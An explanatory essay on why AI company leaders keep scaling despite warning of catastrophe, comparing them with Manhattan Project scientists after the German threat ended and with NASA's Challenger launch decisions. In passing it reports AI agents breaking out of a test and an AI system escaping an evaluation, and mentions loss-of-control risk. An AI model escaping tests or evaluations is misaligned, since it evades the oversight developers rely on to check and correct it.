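# Why AI companies keep scaling while their leaders warn of catastrophe

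## Leaders who warn of catastrophe and keep building

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The heads of four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, have said publicly that AI could end in human extinction or a disaster of comparable size. All four companies still keep scaling, which means building more capable models by using more computing power, data and research effort. A manufacturer that thinks its product might kill people usually withdraws it or keeps quiet about the danger. These companies do neither, and observers disagree about why. Umoh (2026) writes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that at some point a warning has to lead to a decision about what the company will do differently.

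### What the leaders have said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed it. So did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to a review of company communications by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The review lists two co-founders of xAI among the signers but not Elon Musk, who runs the company. But Musk had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in September 2023 he told US senators that the chance that AI would kill everyone was "above zero".

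Altman's tone has changed the most. In 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and urged the Senate to license AI developers. He was milder in 2025, when his essay *The Gentle Singularity* described life during the arrival of superhuman AI as "impressive but manageable". That May he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In September 2026 he returned to the warnings. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported that he fears humans will lose control of AI, and that one person, company or country will use it to dominate everyone else.

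Amodei's emphasis has shifted too. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* focused on what AI could do for medicine and growth because, he later explained, he wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, turned to the dangers and a plan for defeating them. By September he was arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly. He says this proposal made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them.

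Hassabis has been more consistent. In October 2023 he asked governments to treat AI risk as seriously as climate change, and in 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, useful but potentially "terribly destructive". In July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, he asked for safeguards before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, arrives. Musk used to warn that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*, he said that this outcome could count as a success, though he was still concerned about safety.

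Some of the leaders have estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, which people in the industry call p(doom). Musk said at a conference in Saudi Arabia in 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI going bad. Amodei gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In another interview he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was once asked about human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Altman and Hassabis have mostly discussed the risk without giving numbers.

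These figures measure different things. Legg was talking about extinction, while Musk and Amodei used phrases that also cover disasters most people would survive. Press reports that present their numbers as odds of human extinction therefore overstate what the two men said. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the more basic objection that no data support any such percentage, and Axios noted that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Both points are fair, but they do little to resolve the puzzle, because a leader who cannot rule out a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe has much the same reason to hesitate whether the number comes from statistics or a hunch.

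Meanwhile, AI development has sped up. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Early that month OpenAI released its Astra model and, within days, announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Altman had not expected that result so soon, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic was then weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The one exception came from OpenAI, which said in August that it had paused training for two weeks after its AI agents broke out of a test.

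### Whether they mean it

One possible explanation is that the leaders do not believe their own warnings. Scott Alexander (2026) argues against this view in a blog essay, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, and describes three versions of it. In the first, companies warn of danger to advertise their products, because a system clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. In the second, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI does now. The third and most popular version is regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to shut out competitors.

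Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while technology executives grow very rich. After an Anthropic research head wrote in September 2026 that the odds of extinction within a decade exceeded 10%, many commentators suspected fear marketing ahead of the company's share sale. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". The suspicion has a commercial basis. Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it win business customers.

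Alexander's main reply is that Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence before he had a commercial motive to do so. In October 2013, Amodei discussed it in a 62-page recorded debate with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, so he had no product to advertise or rival to keep out. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate, which is close to what he proposed nine years later.

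How much the dates prove depends on the person. For Amodei they are strong evidence. Musk's 2014 warning came nine years before he founded xAI, so it can hardly have been publicity for that company. Altman's case is weaker, because he wrote his 2015 warning the same year he co-founded OpenAI. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that talk of the end of the world could at the time bring an executive attention and tens of millions of dollars from funders who took the danger more seriously. Altman's later changes of tone do not help his case either. He asked for licensing in 2023 but opposed government approval in 2025, when his company had far more to lose from it.

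Another reply is that people with nothing to sell share the worry. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also cites the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award in 2018 and have both campaigned on the danger since 2023. Hinton was not a complete outsider, since he worked at Google until he resigned that year. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the worry, but poor evidence about any particular chief executive, who could repeat a respectable fear without sharing it.

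Most of the rest of the industry plays down the risk of extinction, which one would not expect if warning of it sold products. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. Yann LeCun, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea of existential risk "complete B.S.", and Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and is Hassabis's boss, said in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. When Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown at a San Francisco conference in September 2026, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia told the audience there to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). These statements rule out an industry-wide plot, but one could still suspect individual companies of using the warnings as marketing, since a young company can build a brand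 on caution and Meta or Nvidia could not.

The regulatory version is the hardest to settle from words alone, because a leader who feared catastrophe and one who wanted to burden smaller competitors would both want binding rules. In June 2026 Amodei asked for such rules, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, and said that Anthropic had helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the warnings have also invited measures that no incumbent would choose, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, which these companies are trying to build.

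On balance, the premise holds well for Amodei, reasonably well for Musk and Hassabis, and least securely for Altman. But Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on their website that many leaders may only half-believe the danger. These leaders would accept the arguments in the abstract without expecting, the way one expects traffic when crossing a road, that they and their families will die. The main evidence offered is Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares find no grief or horror in it and infer that he was not really picturing the event. They admit they are guessing, and a flippant remark is weak evidence of anyone's state of mind. Still, half-belief would explain why the leaders talk so calmly, which would be odd if they were either lying outright or fully convinced. It would also mean that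 vivid events should move them more than arguments do. Altman told Fortune that his biggest single wake-up call was an AI system's escape from an evaluation, an event that safety researchers had described in theory for years.

### The rival explanations and what they predict

Since statements cannot settle the matter, the explanations have to differ in what they predict about conduct.

Leaders who did not believe their own warnings would give them only when doing so did not hurt their business. They would not delay a profitable release, turn away a customer or accept an expensive rule because of the danger. One clear case of a leader making a large sacrifice for caution, with no commercial return, would be evidence of that leader's sincerity.

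The strategic explanation takes the leaders at their word that they continue because they judge that stopping alone would leave the world less safe. Their "better us than them" argument is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so a careful developer should be among the leaders. Someone who reasons this way will refuse to pause alone, but will watch rivals closely, adjust to their speed, and stop if they stop. Amodei's September proposal fits this reasoning, since Anthropic alone commits only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, while limits on the pace of progress wait for agreement with others. Musk's remarks in June 2025 made only half of the argument. He said that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator, which implies that his abstention would be useless but not that his participation makes anyone safer. He has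 at times argued that his company must build powerful AI before others do, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of the reason he gave in August 2026.

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Applied to AI companies, it predicts that standards loosen in small steps after uneventful releases, and that the people who loosen them think they are being careful. "Normalization" is also used more loosely. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare Amodei's 10–25% estimated chance of catastrophe with bridge engineering, where designers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance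 of serious structural failure over fifty years. They conclude that AI researchers have grown used to a level of risk, at least 10,000 times higher, that other engineers would find absurd. But frontier AI companies never held the bridge standard, so they cannot have drifted away from it. Showing normalization in Vaughan's sense requires a standard that the company itself adopted and a record of what it did afterwards.

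Structural secrecy occurs when division of labour, hierarchy and specialization keep information about risk from decision-makers, without anyone intending to hide it. If it operates in AI companies, inquiries after an accident should find that specialists knew of a danger that decision-makers had not heard about, or had heard about only in a weakened form. Chief executives who talk about extinction in interviews plainly know of the general danger, but they may not know about a particular fault in a particular system, so evidence of structural secrecy should be sought in that kind of ignorance.

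Organizational sociologists use the term decoupling for a lasting gap between formal policy and practice, or between practice and its intended goal. In the AI industry, these policies are mainly safety frameworks, published documents that link dangerous capabilities in a company's models to required safeguards. According to this explanation, a company follows its framework while compliance is easy, and rewrites, reinterprets or ignores it when it would force a delay. Normalization can also weaken a policy, but it does so gradually, after a series of uneventful releases, whereas decoupling appears when a rule is about to constrain the company.

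The last explanation is money. Its starkest form is the amoral calculator, Robert Kagan and John Scholz's model of an organization that knowingly breaks safety norms when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Such an organization can sincerely believe the warnings and still find that it would receive the gain while most of the harm would fall on others. In a milder form, pressure from schedules, money or rivals discourages caution without any deliberate calculation. This is called production pressure. If either form is right, companies' conduct would be expected to follow their financial obligations, with safety commitments weakening around funding rounds, large contracts and share sales, and holding where breaking them would cost more than keeping them. Altman has denied that this describes OpenAI. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports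 his assurance that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development. He also said that OpenAI's own share sale was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not take place before 2027. The postponement is a concrete step, but his assurance won't be tested until a long pause would cost investors a great deal.

A reason can justify an act without causing it, which complicates all of these tests. When outsiders ask AI researchers why they continue, they often answer that China would otherwise get there first. Yudkowsky and Soares object on their website that nobody gave this answer when OpenAI began, and that people who believed it would at least have raised the idea of a treaty. This objection has lost some force since September 2026, when both Altman and Amodei called for cooperation that would include China or other authoritarian governments. But the distinction between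 cause and justification still holds, because the argument about China could be correct and still have played no part in anyone's decision to start or join an AI company. To tell a cause from a justification, one can ask whether the person held the reason before acting and whether their conduct changes once it no longer applies.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A chief executive may continue for strategic reasons while investors want a return and engineers have grown used to small violations, and each would be part of the cause. A single decision can also fit two explanations equally well. Refusing to pause alone fits both the "better us than them" argument and the wishes of shareholders, and Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The informative cases are therefore those in which the explanations predict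 different decisions, above all a case in which the feared rival drops out of the race. No frontier AI company has yet faced that situation, but the scientists who built the atomic bomb did in the winter of 1944–1945.

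## The atomic bomb project after the German threat ended, 1944–1945

The Manhattan Project, an American-led program with British help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists designed the weapon, and Arthur Compton directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which developed reactors for making plutonium. The project cost $2 billion, and its staff and spending peaked around 1944, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Many of its scientists had joined to get the bomb before Germany did, but that reason disappeared months before the bomb was ready.

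### Why the scientists joined

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. The scientists who joined the bomb project had a "better us than them" argument, and their rival was unusually frightening. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, writes that the refugees from Europe who did much of the work, and their American and British colleagues, joined above all to stop Hitler from getting the weapon first, because Germany had first-rate physicists.

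Almost from the start, officials had a second reason to build the bomb. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president in March 1942 that a German bomb would be an exceedingly serious matter, but also that using the weapon successfully might decide the war. The fear of Germany was still real, and in August 1943 the committee of officials overseeing the project warned that if the war dragged on, the United States might have to endure the first German atomic bombs before it could strike back.

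In late 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found that the German bomb program had made virtually no progress. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, and the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, followed in the New Mexico desert on July 16. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, finds it remarkable that so few people at Los Alamos asked whether to continue, even though they could see that Germany was losing and knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Richard Feynman, one of the younger physicists there, said shortly before his death that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

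Some of the scientists may not have known how little the Germans had achieved. Robert Wilson, who led the group running the laboratory's cyclotron (a particle accelerator), recalled that they understood this only when the war in Europe ended. But that cannot explain why they kept working during the ten weeks between the German surrender and the test.

### Who left and who stayed

Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. His doubts had begun earlier. He recalled that at a dinner in March 1944, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he kept working because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut.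 When he learned in late 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat stopped when the rival stopped, as the strategic explanation predicts. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, he asks why other scientists with the same motive did not. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until Japan was beaten, because they believed the bomb would save many American lives. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared that taking a stand on their own would hurt their careers. Rotblat wrote that these three groups were the scientists with a social conscience, and that the majority had no moral scruples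 about the project and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Rotblat was writing forty years later about other people's motives, and he had an obvious interest in contrasting them with his own. But he also wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation, and Feynman's remark supports his point that absorption in the problem could push the original purpose out of mind. The usual explanations for risky organizations leave out this kind of curiosity. It requires neither a strategic judgment nor a financial interest, and a person can feel it while sincerely fearing the result.

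The authorities also made leaving difficult. When Rotblat announced his intention, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented conversations in the dossier, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. His colleagues therefore did not learn at the time that he thought the job was over.

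In a 1982 interview, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Wilson described putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" was the laboratory's word for the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him he would get into trouble with military intelligence. Wilson held the meeting anyway, some time between January and April 1945, and about twenty people came to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

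Oppenheimer came too, and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that the conference to found the United Nations would soon open in San Francisco. If the delegates didn't know that atomic bombs were possible, their plans for peace would already be out of date. The scientists also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it dramatically. And if the United States could build a bomb, other countries could too. The scientists concluded that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it so that the people organizing the peace would know about it.

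This is a serious argument, but it looks more like a justification for continuing than the cause. Nobody at Los Alamos had joined to inform the United Nations, and Wilson called the conclusion a "rationalization". The argument also had a deadline, and work did not slow down after it passed. The conference opened on April 25, and the delegates signed the UN Charter in June, three weeks before the Trinity test.

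### Dissent in Chicago

The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had largely solved its main technical problems by 1944, and its scientists had more time to think. Byers describes seminars on the future of atomic energy that younger staff organized despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. She also reports some discussion of not even testing the bomb. The contrast with Los Alamos suggests that production pressure affected whether scientists questioned the bomb, since the two laboratories had similar people with similar reasons for joining. But the effect of pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the stage of the work. The Chicago scientists could question the bomb more easily because they had already done most of their part.

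A committee of seven under the physicist James Franck put the Chicago concerns into a report dated June 11, 1945. The committee included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, whose team had first isolated plutonium. *The Franck Report* (1945) rejects the hope that the United States could protect itself for long by keeping its discoveries secret or by building bombs faster than anyone else. The committee expected other countries to have bombs within ten years. It advised against a surprise attack on Japan, which it thought would start an arms race and spoil the chance of international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area instead.

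Franck took the report to Washington the next day. An aide told him, falsely, that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report. Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save, a charge Byers considers false. The Interim Committee, the officials advising on atomic policy, had already recommended on June 1 that the military use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Its scientific panel (Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) reported on June 16 that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

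Szilard then wrote a petition asking the president to rule out atomic attacks in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed this early version, and he softened it to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated July 17, asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The archival list has 70 Chicago signers, including Szilard, though other counts give 68 or 69. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. Neither Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died in April, nor Stimson saw the petition before the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

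The signers wrote that the danger of a German atomic attack had been averted, and that this was why they felt impelled to speak. They asked for restraint in using the bomb, which already existed by then. The Franck committee didn't ask anyone to stop work either. Even among the dissenters, then, the end of the German threat changed opinions about using the bomb far more than willingness to build it.

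### New goals or momentum

The project's continuation after the German threat ended is not evidence of momentum, because the people in charge had other reasons to continue. Before Alsos reported, they were already considering using the bomb against Japan. Makhijani found that the overseeing committee discussed a target as early as May 5, 1943, and favored the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbor in the Pacific. The members reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from it. Later that year the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, an aircraft never meant for Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan.

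Groves told Stimson in April 1945 that the target "was always expected to be Japan". That probably overstates how settled the choice was. Makhijani calls the evidence from 1943 fragmentary and the discussion of Truk as a target speculative. In Time's *The Bomb That Didn’t Drop*, Groves says he promised Roosevelt during the last German offensive, in the winter of 1944–45, that the bomb could be ready for use on Germany. But historians have found no systematic plan to use it in Europe, according to Byers, so Japan was at least not an afterthought.

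The scientists did not know this. When Makhijani showed the 1943 record to Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, Bethe was "amazed" and said that until Germany surrendered, he had believed it was the first target. Groves kept scientists out of such discussions. The effect resembled structural secrecy, except that Groves intended it. Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left in 1943 if they had known, but there is no way to tell.

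The Soviet Union was another reason to continue, and it also predated the German collapse if Rotblat remembered the dinner of March 1944 correctly. By the spring of 1945 officials were writing about it. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that the bomb's purpose was to win the war sooner and save American lives, and that a continued lead in atomic weapons would make the country safer. Stimson (1945), in *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman*, called sharing the weapon a primary question of foreign relations. When Szilard argued for international control to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, Byrnes replied that possessing the bomb would make the Russians more manageable in Eastern Europe.

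Other documents point more to momentum. Congress had not been told what the money was for, and Truman had tried to investigate as a senator in 1944. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded there would be no investigation, and that if it failed Congress would investigate nothing else. Byrnes warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, had trouble finding a clear presidential decision to hold the test, and suggests that the project had so much bureaucratic momentum by late 1944 that the decision may simply have been not to interfere.

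Groves's record of a conversation on March 27, 1945 contains both kinds of reason for continuing, a desire to end the war and a fear of disgrace. The under secretary of war asked him whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves replied that flinching would make a mess of everything, "including the reputations of everyone who had authorized" the work. They agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the necessity of going ahead. The memo doesn't show which reason weighed more.

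The claim that new goals replaced the old one is only half right for the officials. They had wanted a weapon they could use since 1942, and the end of the German program removed one reason among several. Momentum in the strong sense, where a project continues with no purpose left, poorly describes what they did. It describes many of the scientists better, because Germany had been their main reason and they took up others only after the German threat had gone. Most of the physicists kept working after the race with Germany ended, but they returned to universities after Japan surrendered. Wilson, a pacifist before 1941, refused any further part in secret weapons projects.

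### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

The project's physicists also had to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. In the summer of 1942, at a meeting of a few physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat until the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel by train to Michigan to see Compton at his vacation home. Bethe meanwhile did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan in 1991. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes the transcript.

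Teller and Emil Konopinski studied the question further at Los Alamos, and in 1946 they and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would produce energy in hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as X-rays, which escape because the surrounding atmosphere is transparent to them. The reaction could spread only if it produced energy faster than the air lost it. The physicists called the ratio of loss to production the safety factor. It stayed above one at every temperature they considered, even though they assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than was likely. But the margin shrank at very high temperatures, and they thought more work was desirable.

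Bethe said he was completely certain that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere, and that during the test he worried only that the bomb would fizzle. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that in 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not strictly rule ignition out. The measurements came years after the test, from an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge in the early 1950s. They supported the theorists, showing that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

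The best-known part of the story, an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, is also the least reliable. In it, Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller, and presents it as the result of a calculation. After the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the story in 1975, Bethe answered that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance whatever. His objection helps explain the confusion. Comparing the energy gained and lost shows whether a fire can spread but does not by itself produce odds, so a figure like three in a million could only express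 doubt about the calculation.

So there is no good evidence that the project ever worked to a numerical limit. Compton does seem to have worried about the problem. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton treated it as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate site. If Buck quoted Compton accurately, Compton also thought that some risks were too great to take even to beat Hitler. Nobody found out whether he would have acted on that belief, because the physicists' answer allowed the work to continue.

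The physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark has drawn the comparison with AI. In 2025 he urged companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his term for the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligent system, and his own estimate was 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". Physicists could address Teller's question by using theory to bound two quantities, but nobody has an equivalent equation for the control of AI. The comparison is more informative about tolerance for risk. Amodei's lowest estimate, 10%, is more than 30,000 times the limit attributed to Compton, though it does not refer only to extinction.

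## NASA before the Challenger launch, 1977–1986

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its two booster rockets had leaked burning gas. Engineers had known of problems with these joints for more than eight years, and some of them had argued against the launch the evening before. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Diane Vaughan summarizes her long study of how NASA came to launch anyway. She uses normalization of deviance and structural secrecy to explain the decisions of people who believed that what they were doing was safe.

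### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Morton Thiokol, a contractor with a plant in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel segments packed with solid fuel, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The secondary ring was a backup for the primary, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. According to *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA originally expected hot gas to touch the rings, but both later departed from that standard.

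In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would squeeze the metal parts of the joint together around the rings. Instead the parts bent away from each other, which would loosen their grip on the rings just after ignition. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems, but engineers at Marshall did. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos warning that a leak could be catastrophic, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. Investigators found no reply to either. NASA kept the joint but tightened the fit with larger rings and thicker shims.

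In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as 1R. The "1" meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle, and the "R" meant that there was a working backup. But according to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure.

The shuttle first flew in April 1981. On its second flight, that November, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint on a recovered booster. NASA held a series of readiness reviews before each flight, starting with the contractor and ending at headquarters. Nobody mentioned the erosion in the top-level review for the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

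More tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not work, and in December they removed the "R". The new entry listed the effect of a leak as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew". Since a NASA rule required such systems to survive a single failure, the shuttle now needed a waiver to fly. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one in March 1983, days before the next launch. Two other officials told investigators that he did so to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied. He said that people in the program considered the boosters among the least worrying parts of the shuttle. Many of them still thought the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

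### How the damage became acceptable

In February 1984 a shuttle came back with erosion on two primary O-rings. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held. Thiokol's engineers therefore recommended flying again and accepting some erosion, although the margin was only about 5%. Any erosion had once been a sign that the joint was not working as designed, but after the calculation, erosion of less than 0.090 inches counted as expected behavior.

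One safety check made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty that could let hot gas reach the rings. Thiokol and NASA knew this and raised the pressure anyway, because they wanted to be sure that each joint passed. In the rocket nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% after one increase in pressure and to 88% after another.

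A launch in January 1985 was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F. Hot gas got past a primary ring and, for the first time, heated the secondary ring behind it. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might have the same trouble, but called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable".

Worse damage followed in April, but engineers did not discover it until they took apart a nozzle joint in June. The primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and then damaged the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger. He reasoned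 that the old leak check had been too weak to reveal a bad ring and that the new one would catch it. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis of the nozzle joint had proved wrong, the analysis of the other joints was suspect too.

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times. Fourteen of those flights had erosion, leaking gas or signs of heat on the rings, by a count from the commission's table. Nine of the last ten flights had some damage. On seven of the 14, the trouble affected the field joints, which workers assembled at the launch site. The joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. NASA lost one flight's boosters at sea, so their condition is unknown.

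Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his vice president in July 1985 that a leak in a field joint could kill people, and the company set up a task force. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked with the task force, began a report on its delays with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the task force had not solved it. Brian Russell, who wrote the request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it". On January 23, five days before the launch, the problem was marked as closed in NASA's records, which Mulloy later called a mistake.

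### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch time on the morning of January 28 was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would not move fast enough to fill the joint as it opened. Vaughan counts 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida who took part in a teleconference the evening before the launch. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, contains testimony about much of what they said.

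Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and said NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. The engineers' evidence had gaps. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F.

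Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to confer privately and took half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said the decision was now up to management and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol told NASA it recommended launching. Participants in Alabama and Florida did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other sites had expected Thiokol's advice to stop the launch.

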